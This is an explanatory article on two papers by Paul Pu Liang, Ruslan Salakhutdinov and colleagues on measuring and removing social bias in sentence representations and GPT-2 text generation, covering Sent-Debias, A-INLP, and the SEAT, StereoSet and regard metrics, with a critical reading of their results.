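# Ruslan Salakhutdinov's work with Paul Pu Liang on social biases in language models

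## Measuring and removing social bias in text representations

Language models learn stereotypes from the large collections of human writing they are trained on. Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, co-wrote two papers on measuring these social biases and reducing them in existing models. Both came out of his work with Paul Pu Liang, then his doctoral student, and Louis-Philippe Morency, Liang's other advisor.

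*Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (2020), by Liang, Li and colleagues, introduced Sent-Debias, a method for removing gender and religious bias from numerical representations of sentences. It appeared at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models* (2021), by Liang, Wu and colleagues, addressed bias in the text a model generates. Its method, A-INLP, adjusts the model's predictions word by word. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

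Salakhutdinov is the fifth of six authors on the ACL paper and the last of four on the ICML paper. Liang is the first author and the contact for both. Machine-learning papers usually list the person who did most of the work first and the supervisors last. That convention fits a 2021 profile from Facebook, where Liang held a research fellowship, which describes Liang as a CMU doctoral student advised by Morency and Salakhutdinov. Liang is now an assistant professor at the MIT Media Lab.

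Both papers deal with representational bias, meaning harm in how a system portrays social groups. Stereotyping is the main case. In the ICML paper, Liang and colleagues also count denigrating language, text that misrepresents how common a group is in the population, and systems that work worse for some groups than for others. They leave allocational harm, the unfair distribution of things like jobs and credit, to future work. In practice, representational bias can lead to allocational harm. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, give the example of a search engine looking for a computer science student at CMU among web pages that differ only in the student's name. If the engine's vectors place "John" closer than "Mary" to computing terms, John's page ranks higher, and Mary can lose an opportunity because of the stereotype.

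### Vectors for words, sentences and contexts

A model computes with numbers, so it represents each piece of text as a vector, a list of numbers also called an embedding or a representation. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, gives each word 300 numbers. Words that occur in similar surroundings have vectors close together, and directions in the space reflect meaning. For example, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". Bolukbasi and colleagues used the same arithmetic on vectors learned from Google News articles to complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to", and got "homemaker".

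GloVe stores one fixed vector per word. Sentence encoders such as BERT and ELMo instead process a whole sentence and produce a vector for it, so the contribution of a word depends on its neighbours. A text generator such as GPT-2 does something similar with unfinished text. It condenses everything written so far into a context vector f(c), multiplies that with the vector e(w) of every word in its vocabulary, and turns the products into probabilities for the next word:

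p(w | c) = exp(e(w) · f(c)) / Σ exp(e(v) · f(c)), summed over all words v in the vocabulary

A word becomes likely when its vector points the same way as the context vector. If "the man worked as a" and "the woman worked as a" give different context vectors, they can give different probabilities for "doctor". Editing the context vector changes what the model writes next.

Training encoders like BERT took hundreds of machines several weeks, as Liang and colleagues note in the ACL paper, so retraining them each time a new bias is found is impractical. They therefore work on post-hoc debiasing, which edits the vectors a finished model produces without retraining it.

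### The association test behind SEAT

The standard measure of bias in vectors goes back to Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists infer people's associations from how readily they pair concepts. Their version, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), replaces human responses with the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

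The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. Let X be "engineer" and "scientist", Y "nurse" and "teacher", A a set of male words and B a set of female words. The association of a single target word w is

s(w, A, B) = mean cosine of w with the words in A − mean cosine of w with the words in B

and the effect size is

d = (mean s over X − mean s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y)

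Suppose that s is 0.30 for "engineer", 0.20 for "scientist", −0.10 for "nurse" and 0 for "teacher". The mean is 0.25 for the first two words and −0.05 for the last two, so the numerator is 0.30. The four values have an overall mean of 0.10, and their squared distances from it add up to 0.10. Dividing by three (one less than the number of words) and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of 0.183, so d is about 1.64. An effect size of 0 would mean no measured difference, and a negative one would mean that the association runs against the stereotype.

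Dividing by four instead of three when computing the standard deviation in the denominator would raise d to 1.90. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, confirm that Caliskan's team used the sample standard deviation, which divides by three here. Some later work prints a different formula. *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (2022), for example, takes the standard deviation over the attribute sentences. The effect size also measures how cleanly the two sets separate and does not reflect how far apart they lie. If all four values of s in the example were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.64.

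A permutation test measures statistical significance by randomly reshuffling the target words into two sets of equal size and counting how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the real one. In GloVe vectors, Caliskan and colleagues found that male names were more closely associated with career words and female names with family words, with an effect size of 1.81 (p < 0.001).

May's team extended the test to sentences as the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). They put each word into bland templates, such as "This is" followed by the word, and applied the same formulas to the resulting sentence vectors. The career and family test gave 1.74 for sentences encoded as plain averages of GloVe vectors and 0.08 for BERT.

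May and colleagues warn against concluding that BERT is nearly free of this stereotype, because SEAT can detect a bias but cannot rule one out. Some of its results were also hard to believe. On BERT, two tests of almost the same stereotype gave p-values of 0.00001 (men with mathematics over the arts) and 0.14 (men with science over the arts). May and colleagues suspected that cosine similarity may be a poor measure for newer encoders. SEAT scores close to zero are therefore fairly weak evidence that a debiasing method has worked.

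### StereoSet and perplexity

*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) instead measures bias by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to sentences. The benchmark has 16,995 items on gender, profession, race and religion. One item reads "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with the options "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). Other items offer three follow-up sentences instead of three words. Crowdworkers in the United States wrote the items, so the stereotypes are American. The team kept an item only if at least three of five other workers agreed on its labels, and 83% of the items passed.

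Three scores come out of it:

- The language modelling score (LM) is the percentage of comparisons in which the model ranks a meaningful option above the unrelated one. The ideal is 100.
- The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of items in which the model ranks the stereotype above the anti-stereotype. The ideal is 50, so a lower score is not always a better one.
- The combined score is ICAT = LM × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50, with an ideal of 100.

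A model with an LM of 90 and an SS of either 60 or 40 gets an ICAT score of 90 × 40 / 50 = 72. Random guessing yields 50 on all three scores, so a fluent but strongly biased model with an LM of 90 and an SS of 75 ranks below a random one, with an ICAT score of 45. The SS is also an average, so a model that always favoured stereotypes about half of the groups and always rejected them about the other half would look perfectly balanced. Researchers have kept using the benchmark despite these limitations. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) reports a version of ICAT that runs from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

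The LM score is included because a model can lose its bias by becoming useless. Perplexity is used to check for the same problem on ordinary text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each actual next word. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Lower is better, and a sharp rise after debiasing means that the edit damaged the model's ability to predict text.

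### Finding the directions to remove

Most post-hoc methods assume that the difference between social groups lies along a few directions in the vector space, called the bias subspace. The main difficulty is finding these directions, which the methods then delete on the assumption that everything else will be preserved.

Bolukbasi and colleagues' method, Hard-Debias, takes ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and subtracts one vector from the other within each pair. The ten differences do not point in exactly the same direction, partly because words have other senses (one can "man" a station). To extract what the differences share, the team used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. A single direction explained most of the variation, and the team treated it as the gender direction, g.

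The next step, "neutralize", removes that direction from every word that ought to be neutral:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

In two dimensions, with g = (1, 0), the vector (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.8), which the method then rescales to length 1. Words that are gendered by definition, like "grandmother", keep their gender component. A further step, "equalize", shifts each gendered pair until both members are equally far from every neutral word, so that "babysit" is no closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather". This step also removes legitimate differences in meaning, such as the verb sense of "grandfather" in "to grandfather a regulation", which "grandmother" lacks.

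Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, use a classifier to find the directions instead of choosing pairs by hand. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, then projects the vectors onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which the classifier's output is zero. When the classifier has a single weight vector, this is the same subtraction as in Hard-Debias, with a learned direction in place of g. One round is seldom enough because other directions still contain information about gender. INLP therefore trains a new classifier on the projected vectors, removes its directions too, and repeats the process until no linear classifier predicts gender better than guessing.

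On GloVe vectors, 35 rounds of removing learned directions reduced a linear classifier's accuracy in distinguishing male-leaning and female-leaning words from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions taken from hand-picked pairs lowered it only to 80.7%. People choosing pairs by hand evidently miss some of the ways text encodes gender.

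INLP can also remove useful information. When Ravfogel and colleagues used BERT vectors to predict people's professions from short biographies, INLP roughly halved the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised the right profession, from 0.184 to 0.095, but overall accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. INLP's many rounds may not be necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one well-chosen projection protects about as well against linear classifiers and changes the rest of the space less.

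### What debiasing leaves behind

A year before INLP, Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined word vectors after Hard-Debias and found gender still in them. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words, leaving out words like "queen" that are gendered by definition, and clustered the debiased vectors into two groups without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original gender leaning for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words predicted the original leaning of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy, down from 98.25% before debiasing.

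This happens because deleting one direction hardly changes the distances between neutral words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Bolukbasi's team had noticed such indirect bias but had not measured how much of it remained after applying their method. Gonen and Goldberg consider it the more serious problem, because a program that screens résumés could learn to favour men from these neighbouring words, even with no explicit mention of gender.

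INLP partly solves this problem. When Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the checks on their own vectors, the match between clusters and gender nearly disappeared, and the type of classifier that Gonen and Goldberg used did no better than chance. But a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

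## Sent-Debias: removing bias from sentence representations

Liang and colleagues designed Sent-Debias to extend Hard-Debias from words to sentences. Hard-Debias works from short lists of words, which is practical because a vocabulary is finite. But nobody can list all the sentences in which "she" might occur, and an encoder such as BERT produces a different vector for each one. Sent-Debias has four steps: choose words that name the social groups, put them into natural sentences, find the directions along which the vectors of those sentences differ, and subtract the components along these directions from the vector of any new sentence.

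The team assumed that all sentences share a single bias subspace. The direction that separates "The boy is coding" from "The girl is coding" should also separate "The boys at the playground" from "The girls at the playground". Vargas and Cotterell (2020) found some support for the simpler idea that gender in word vectors lies in a linear subspace. In *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, they compared Hard-Debias with non-linear versions of it and found that the non-linear versions had no significant advantage. However, they did not test sentence encoders, and matching a non-linear Hard-Debias is a modest standard, given how much gender information Gonen and Goldberg found after debiasing.

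### Building the sentence pairs

For gender, the team chose ten word pairs, such as man/woman, his/her and John/Mary. For religion, they used six triplets covering Judaism, Christianity and Islam, including synagogue/church/mosque and rabbi/priest/imam. The words in each pair or triplet should differ in meaning only by the group they refer to. The religious terms match only approximately, since a priest and an imam, for instance, have different roles. Such differences can also end up in the bias subspace.

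The easiest way to turn these words into sentences is to use bland templates, as SEAT does. Liang's team expected more varied sentences to give a better estimate of the subspace, so they collected real ones from five sources:

- WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, of which they used the first 10% (24.0 words per sentence on average)
- the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of written movie reviews (19.2 words)
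- POM, a set of spoken video reviews by 1,000 people (16.0 words)
- Reddit discussions about politics, electronics and relationships (13.6 words)
- MELD, dialogue from the television series *Friends* (8.1 words)

Whenever a sentence contained one of the chosen words, they made a copy with the counterpart from each other group. For example, "and his family is, like, incredibly confused", from POM, yields a second sentence with "her" in place of "his". A sentence about Jewish history yields two more, about Christian and Muslim history. The sentences in each set share their topic, length and style, so most of the difference between their vectors should come from the group word. But because the list pairs "her" only with "his", "I saw her" would become "I saw his".

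### Finding the bias subspace

The encoder then turns each sentence into a vector, which for BERT has 768 numbers. As in Hard-Debias, principal component analysis (PCA) extracts the bias subspace. The user chooses the number of directions in this subspace, k, which is usually 1 according to *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package that includes Sent-Debias.

Before running PCA, one has to centre the vectors by subtracting a mean, and the choice of mean matters a great deal. Suppose that sentence vectors have only two numbers, the first for gender and the second for topic, and that two sentences on different topics each have a male and a female version:

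| | Male version | Female version |
|---|---|---|
| First topic | (1, 3) | (−1, 3) |
| Second topic | (1, −3) | (−1, −3) |

Topic varies more than gender here, so PCA on the raw vectors would return the topic axis. Centring each pair on its mean removes the variation in topic. The first pair has a mean of (0, 3), and subtracting it leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The second pair has a mean of (0, −3), and subtracting it leaves the same two vectors. All the remaining variation lies along the gender axis, so PCA returns that axis.

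Centring each gender's whole set instead removes the difference between the genders. The male sentences have a mean of (1, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 3) and (0, −3). The female sentences have a mean of (−1, 0), and subtracting it leaves the same two points. The remaining variation is all in topic, so PCA returns the topic direction.

Read literally, the ACL paper's equation for the subspace describes the version that returns topic, because it subtracts μ_j, which Liang and colleagues define as the mean of all the sentence vectors for group j. This is most likely a slip in the notation. Their pseudocode has μ_i instead, and i numbers the pairs. Their ICML paper gives a similar equation for word vectors that clearly centres each pair or triplet. That equation comes from *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (Manzini, Lim and colleagues, 2019), which extended Hard-Debias from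 two groups to several and shares an author, Yao Chong Lim, with the ACL paper. Hard-Debias also centres each pair, as Vargas and Cotterell show. The printed index is therefore no reason to doubt the experiments.

Triplets work the same way, except that the differences among three vectors can span two directions instead of one. Manzini and colleagues note that a subspace for several groups, such as three religions, lacks the distinct ends that a gender direction has for male and female. One can still calculate how large a vector's bias component is, but not find the extreme for each religion.

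### Subtracting it

The last step removes the bias component from a sentence vector h:

h′ = h − Σ (h · v) v, summed over the k directions v in the bias subspace

With the gender axis v = (1, 0), the vector (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.8), just as a word vector would under Hard-Debias. If PCA had returned the topic axis, the result would have been (0.6, 0), which removes the topic and leaves the gender component intact. ELMo produces a sequence of vectors for each sentence, so the team averaged the sequence to find the gender direction, then removed that direction from every vector in it.

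Sent-Debias uses the "neutralize" step of Hard-Debias. Liang and colleagues skipped the "equalize" step, which would shift matching gendered sentences until they were equally far from every neutral one. Equalizing requires a list of the pairs to shift, and no one can list every sentence that contains "man" or "woman". They argue that the method still works without it, because the edited vectors are at right angles to the bias subspace whatever their length. But that subspace contains only the directions PCA found, and two matching sentences can still differ along others.

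### Results on gender

The team ran six SEAT tests of gender stereotypes, comparing career with family, mathematics with the arts, and science with the arts, each once with names and once with terms such as "man" and "woman". On pretrained BERT, Sent-Debias lowered the mean absolute effect size from 0.354 to 0.256. A version that used simple templates to find the subspace lowered it to 0.298, so natural sentences account for less than half of the improvement.

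Two other baselines averaged debiased word vectors into a sentence vector. They scored worse than unedited BERT, with 0.565 for FastText word vectors and 0.861 for BERT's own. Liang and colleagues conclude that debiasing words is not sufficient, but they do not report the averages' scores before debiasing, which weakens the comparison. Those scores may already have been high, as they were for averaged GloVe vectors in the tests by May's team.

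Five of the six tests moved closer to zero on pretrained BERT. The sixth, the career and family test with gendered terms, went from 0.108 to −0.437, so a slight stereotype became a larger association in the opposite direction.

Results were more mixed on the other encoders. Developers usually fine-tune BERT, or train it further on a particular task, which changes its vectors. The team fine-tuned it on three tasks: SST-2 (whether a movie review is positive or negative), CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) and QNLI (whether a sentence contains the answer to a question). The means below are averages of the absolute effect sizes in the paper.

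| Encoder | Tests closer to zero | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained BERT | 5 of 6 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| BERT fine-tuned on SST-2 | 3 of 6 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| BERT fine-tuned on CoLA | 2 of 6 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| BERT fine-tuned on QNLI | 4 of 6 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| ELMo | 4 of 6 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

Of the 30 effect sizes, 18 moved closer to zero. Thirty coin flips would give 18 or more heads about 18% of the time, so this count is weak evidence of a general improvement. The mean fell in four of the five settings, though only barely for ELMo, and rose for BERT fine-tuned on CoLA.

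The effect size may explain some of the reversals, because it doesn't measure how large the associations are. Once the main gender direction is removed, small leftover differences can produce a large effect size with either sign. For example, on BERT fine-tuned on QNLI, the effect size for the science and arts test with gendered terms went from −0.087 to 0.716.

Fine-tuning alone also changed the scores. BERT fine-tuned on CoLA had a lower mean score before debiasing than pretrained BERT had after it. Liang and colleagues advise against relying on fine-tuning to reduce bias, because it gives developers no control over which biases change and can make some worse. But their figures for the mathematics and arts test with gendered terms (test C7) are inconsistent. In the text, the effect size is 0.542 for pretrained BERT, −0.033 after fine-tuning on SST-2 and 0.288 after fine-tuning on CoLA.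 In the results table, the corresponding values are 0.253, −0.219 and 0.268. The table therefore shows a slight increase after fine-tuning on CoLA, where the text reports a drop of nearly half.

### Results on religion

SEAT compares two groups at a time. For three religions, the team used a score called MAC, which Manzini and colleagues had introduced for word vectors. The name stands for "mean average cosine similarity", but the score actually averages cosine distances, which are 1 minus the cosine. It needs a set of target words T, such as "church", "synagogue" and "mosque", and one or more sets of attribute words that should have no link to any of them, such as "violent" and "conservative". For a target t and an attribute set A,

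S(t, A) = mean of 1 − cos(t, a) over all words a in A

and MAC is the mean of S over all targets and attribute sets. It runs from 0 to 2. A score of 1 counts as least biased, because it means that targets and attributes are at right angles on average.

By this measure, Sent-Debias reduced religious bias in all three settings tested. MAC went from 0.035 to 0.379 on pretrained BERT, from 1.200 to 1.000 after fine-tuning on SST-2, and from 0.243 to 0.757 after fine-tuning on CoLA.

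These results are more consistent than those for gender, but MAC is a crude measure. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) points out that it uses direct associations and does not contrast the groups. Suppose words for one religion have an average distance of 0.8 from a set of insults and words for another have an average distance of 1.2. These average to a perfect score of 1, even though the first religion is closer to the insults. If both distances were 0.8, the score would indicate bias even though the two religions were equally close to the insults.

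The score of 0.035 for pretrained BERT also corresponds to an average cosine of 0.965, so the test sentences had nearly parallel vectors, whatever their subject. A rise from that level could simply mean that the vectors had spread out. Liang and colleagues misread the scale when they cite the changes from 0.035 to 1.200 and 0.243 as a sign that fine-tuning can amplify bias, since both changes bring the score closer to 1.

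### How many templates, and how varied

Two further experiments tested whether the number and variety of sentences matter. In the first, the team divided 13,750 WikiText-2 templates into five equal parts, estimated the subspace from every combination of parts, and measured the mean absolute effect size each time. The effect size tended to fall as the number of templates grew on BERT fine-tuned on SST-2, while on BERT fine-tuned on QNLI it fell and then levelled off.

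For the second, they kept the total at 1,080 templates and drew them from one, two, three or four of the sources, leaving out MELD. Again, the effect size tended to fall as the number of sources grew. This is the better evidence for using varied text, since the amount of text stayed the same.

Liang and colleagues also found that results varied less with more templates, which they take as a sign of greater stability. Part of that drop in variation comes from the experiment's design. Any two combinations of four of the five parts share three, and only one combination contains all five, so the larger samples could differ less from one another.

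### The cost to other tasks

To check whether the edited vectors were still useful, the team trained classifiers on them for the same tasks. Higher scores are better:

| Encoder | SST-2 | QNLI | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.7 | 91.3 | 57.6 |
| BERT after debiasing | 89.1 | 90.6 | 55.4 |
| ELMo | 89.6 | – | 39.1 |
| ELMo after debiasing | 90.0 | – | 37.1 |

Liang and colleagues describe the decreases as small. That is fair for QNLI, but on SST-2 the share of reviews that BERT misclassified rose by about half, from 7.3% to 10.9%. They suggest that labels in sentiment datasets correlate with gender, so a classifier loses a clue when gender information is removed. If so, part of the lost accuracy depended on a bias in the data. For CoLA, they suggest that debiasing may create a mismatch between a pronoun and the rest of its sentence, which would make grammar harder to judge.

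### Limits the authors acknowledge

Liang and colleagues stress that neither MAC nor SEAT can rule out bias, and that Sent-Debias does not remove all of the bias these tests measure. They ran every experiment in English and treated gender as binary. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) later adapted the method to Dutch, using 30,000 sentence pairs built from Wikipedia.

Another problem is that some sentences should keep their gender information. "She gave birth to me" is about a woman, and removing that information makes its vector less accurate. Hard-Debias avoids this by leaving words like "grandmother" out of the neutralize step, but there is no practical way to sort all possible sentences into neutral and gendered ones. The team therefore edited every sentence in the task experiments. *Bias Score*, a paper on estimating gender bias in individual sentences, identifies this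 failure to recognise neutral sentences as a general problem for sentence debiasing.

Sent-Debias also has to be repeated for each version of a model. Fine-tuning changes BERT's vectors, so the team had to estimate the bias subspace again for every task. Further fine-tuning can bring bias back if the new training data contain it.

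## A-INLP: measuring and reducing bias in generated text

Sent-Debias edits the vector of a finished sentence, whereas a text generator chooses one word at a time. A stereotype can therefore appear in a single word choice or only in the sentence as a whole. In the ICML paper, Liang and colleagues call these local and global bias. They define a measure for each and then present their method, A-INLP.

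### Local bias

A model has local bias if its next-word probabilities change when only the social group in the context changes. To test a context such as "he worked as a", one replaces "he" with "she" and compares the two sets of probabilities. Liang and colleagues use two standard measures of how far apart two probability distributions p and q lie, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the squared Hellinger distance:

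KL = Σ p(w) ln(p(w) / q(w))

H² = 1 − Σ √(p(w) q(w))

Both sums run over every word w in the vocabulary, and both measures are zero when the distributions are identical.

Suppose that the vocabulary has only two words, and that a model gives "doctor" and "nurse" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 after "he worked as a", but 0.3 and 0.7 after "she worked as a". Then

KL = 0.6 ln(0.6 / 0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4 / 0.7) ≈ 0.416 − 0.224 ≈ 0.19 nats

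A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. H² is about 0.05 in either order. Taking "she" first changes the KL divergence slightly, to 0.18.

Unlike SEAT, which checks a fixed list of attribute words, these measures cover the whole vocabulary and give more weight to likely words. But they also count differences that are correct. After "the woman picked up", a competent model should make "her" more likely than "his", so even an unbiased model would not score zero. Liang and colleagues refer to distributions that differ "significantly" but set no threshold.

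The problem persists. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models to respond consistently to prompts that differ only in race or gender. They note that matching next-word probabilities also penalises harmless differences in names and pronouns, and developed alternatives that use ratings of whole responses.

### Global bias and regard

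Global bias is the absolute difference |g(s₁) − g(s₂)|, where s₁ and s₂ are the sentences the model produces by completing the two versions of the context, and g is a classifier. The classifier can rate either sentiment, which is the overall tone of a text, or regard, which is how the text makes a particular group look. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced regard and includes examples where the two differ. A sentence about a pimp whose friend was happy has positive sentiment but negative regard for the pimp, while a sentence about someone known for his kindness who died alone has negative sentiment but positive regard.

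Sheng's team built its regard classifier by fine-tuning BERT on 212 labelled sentences. It reached an accuracy of about 78%, and the final test set had only 30 sentences. The labelled sentences came from prompts about gender, race and sexual orientation, but Liang and colleagues also used the classifier to measure global bias for religion. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) uses it only for gender and race, because of the data the classifier was trained on.

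A model can have strong local bias without strong global bias. If it makes every man a doctor and every woman a nurse, its local bias is strong, but sentences about the two jobs may show equally positive regard. Small differences at each word can also add up to very different sentences.

### Separating bias from context

Liang and colleagues use the sentence "The man performing surgery on a patient is a ___" to illustrate the main difficulty. A model may favour "doctor" because it associates men with doctors, which is a bias, and because it associates surgery with doctors, which is correct. A fair model should give "doctor" the same high probability when the sentence is about a woman. In the paper's introduction, they mistakenly call for equal probabilities for "doctor" and "nurse", which would discard the information about surgery. Their formal definition avoids this mistake by comparing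 the probability of the same word across groups.

The team therefore scored language ability separately. They checked whether the debiased model still gave a high probability to the word that actually came next, in both versions of the context. They also measured how far its predictions had moved from the original model's, again with KL divergence or Hellinger distance. The drawback of this second measure is that removing a bias also moves the predictions, so it counts as damage.

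Testing for both kinds of association requires contexts with real content. Sheng's prompts are short templates such as "The woman worked as", with no other content, such as surgery, whose associations should be preserved. Liang and colleagues searched 948,573 sentences from the five sources they had used for Sent-Debias and found 16,338 contexts that mention a relevant group, 15,162 for gender and 1,176 for religion. Nearly half of the religious contexts contain the word "church", so they lean heavily towards Christianity.

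The scores were calculated from far fewer contexts. The team sampled 100 contexts per group and generated the swapped versions to measure bias, and used 50 per group to measure language ability.

### Finding sensitive words

A-INLP first identifies words at risk of carrying a stereotype. The team computed a bias subspace from the GloVe vectors of ten gender pairs and six religious triplets, much like those in the ACL paper. They then measured how far each word in the vocabulary extends along that subspace and took the 500 words with the largest values as the bias-sensitive set.

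The top words for women include "sassy", "midwife" and "supermodel", and those for men include "captain", "president" and "war". Those for Islam include "terrorists" and "jihad", but also "mosque", "quran" and common names such as "Ali". Five annotators judged 32% of the top 100 words for Islam to be severely negative. The method thus picks up any word linked to a group, including many whose link is harmless.

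GPT-2's own word vectors gave worse lists than GloVe's. Words such as "the", "in" and "and" came out as strongly male, and "protein" and "aircraft" as Muslim. GloVe avoids most of this noise, but GPT-2 splits many words into fragments that have no GloVe vector, so the search can miss those words.

### Training the classifier

Next, the method uses INLP to build a projection that removes information about the group from the context vector. The team collected 6,000 contexts for INLP's linear classifiers and sorted them into three classes for both gender and religion. They used 2,940 of the contexts for training.

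A classifier trained only on simple templates was right 91.4% of the time on templates but only 53.6% on natural sentences. Adding natural sentences and sentence fragments to the training data raised accuracy on natural sentences to 63.7%, the best result on natural text. Guessing among three equally common classes would give 33%. INLP can only remove what its classifiers detect, so their weakness on natural text limits the whole method, and Liang and colleagues found bias in natural contexts much harder to reduce.

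Liang, Salakhutdinov and their colleagues ran 80 rounds of INLP for gender and 50 for religion, after which the linear classifier's accuracy was around 33%. They conclude that the vectors no longer contain distinguishable bias information. This holds only for linear classifiers, as the INLP paper had already shown with a neural network. Linear information still matters most here, because GPT-2 scores each possible next word by its dot product with the context vector. But Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the protection holds on average over a dataset, so a classifier may still recover gender within a subset, such as texts about nurses.

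A three-class classifier can use up to three directions, so 80 rounds could remove as many as 240 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2's context vector. Ravfogel and colleagues retrained the final layer of their profession classifier after the projection so that it could adapt to the reduced vectors. A-INLP multiplies the projected context vector by GPT-2's original word vectors without retraining them.

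### Mixing the two predictions

At each word, A-INLP computes the original prediction p\* and a debiased prediction p̂. The debiased one uses the same formula as before, with the projected vector P f(c) in place of f(c). The final prediction is a weighted average:

p = α p̂ + (1 − α) p\*

With α = 0 the model is unchanged, and with α = 1 it is plain INLP. In the doctor and nurse example, if projection gives "doctor" a probability of 0.45 after both "he" and "she", then α = 0.5 gives it 0.525 after "he" and 0.375 after "she". This halves the gap, from 0.30 to 0.15, but cuts the KL divergence by about three quarters, from 0.19 to 0.05. KL divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the gap, so a small α looks more effective when measured by KL divergence than by the gap.

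Newer methods still blend two predictions at each word. In *COFT*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) obtain the second prediction by masking the words in the prompt that name a group. They argue that a fixed projection cannot adapt to the prompt and may suppress legitimate content.

A user of A-INLP can set one α for all words or let the method compute a new one each time. For the computed version, it takes the k most likely next words and keeps those in the bias-sensitive set. Each remaining word w has an original probability p\*(w) and a bias value q(w), its projection onto the bias subspace. Then

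α = Σ p\*(w) q(w) / Σ p\*(w)

If two sensitive words remain, one with probability 0.20 and bias 0.9 and the other with probability 0.05 and bias 0.4, the result is

α = (0.20 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.4) / (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80

The formula for α divides by the total probability of the sensitive words, so α is their average bias. Liang and colleagues instead describe it as reflecting how many of the likely next words are sensitive. If both words were ten times less likely, α would still be 0.80, although neutral words would hold 97.5% of the probability. If the only sensitive word among the top k had a probability of 0.001 and a bias of 0.9, α would be 0.9. The method can therefore edit a prediction heavily even when a biased word is unlikely.

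The team also tested A-Subspace, which replaces the INLP projection with the simpler subtraction of a bias subspace, as in Hard-Debias.

### Results on GPT-2

All the experiments used GPT-2. As α increased, local bias fell and language ability got worse. Plain INLP, at the maximum α, was the fairest and least capable version. In many of the tests, the first reductions in bias came with little loss of language ability. Liang and colleagues call this promising, though for local bias the squared relationship described above partly explains it. Global bias changed less regularly with α, which they attribute to randomness in the generated text.

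For gender, the team compared the shares of completions with positive, neutral and negative regard. A gap of 0.160 means the shares for men and women differ by 16 percentage points. The "respect" prompts use templates such as "was known for", and the "occupation" prompts use templates such as "worked as".

| Prompts | Regard | Gap in GPT-2 | Gap with A-INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | Positive | 0.026 | 0.004 |
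| Respect | Neutral | 0.134 | 0.000 |
| Respect | Negative | 0.160 | 0.003 |
| Occupation | Positive | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Occupation | Neutral | 0.088 | 0.046 |
| Occupation | Negative | 0.084 | 0.034 |

Liang and colleagues write that A-INLP effectively equalises regard, which is true of the respect prompts. On the occupation prompts, the neutral and negative gaps shrank by about half, and the positive gap widened from 0.004 to 0.012. The widening is small enough to be noise, but the paper gives no margins of error for any of these figures.

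The StereoSet results differ sharply between religion and gender. The team trained two versions of the projection for religion, one for 30 epochs (passes through the training data) and one for 15. The table gives the better of two A-INLP results for gender.

| Topic | Model | LM (ideal 100) | SS (ideal 50) | ICAT (ideal 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | GPT-2 | 88.46 | 58.02 | 74.27 |
| Religion | INLP, 30 epochs | 82.83 | 55.91 | 73.04 |
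| Religion | A-INLP, 30 epochs | 89.13 | 54.57 | 80.97 |
| Religion | INLP, 15 epochs | 86.64 | 50.16 | 86.36 |
| Religion | A-INLP, 15 epochs | 88.55 | 49.98 | 88.51 |
| Gender | GPT-2 | 93.28 | 62.67 | 69.65 |
| Gender | A-INLP | 91.68 | 60.56 | 72.32 |

On religion, A-INLP brought the stereotype score from 58.02 to 49.98, almost exactly the ideal of 50, with no loss of language ability. Plain INLP came nearly as close (50.16), but its LM score fell by about 2 points. In this comparison, the projection accounted for most of the reduction in bias, and mixing mainly helped keep the model fluent.

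The religion result warrants caution for two reasons. StereoSet covers religion with only 12 target terms, and Nadeem and colleagues average the score over terms, so a few of them can change it a lot. Plain INLP also did better on both bias and language ability with 15 epochs than with 30, which is unexpected because elsewhere in the paper more rounds of projection remove more bias but reduce language ability.

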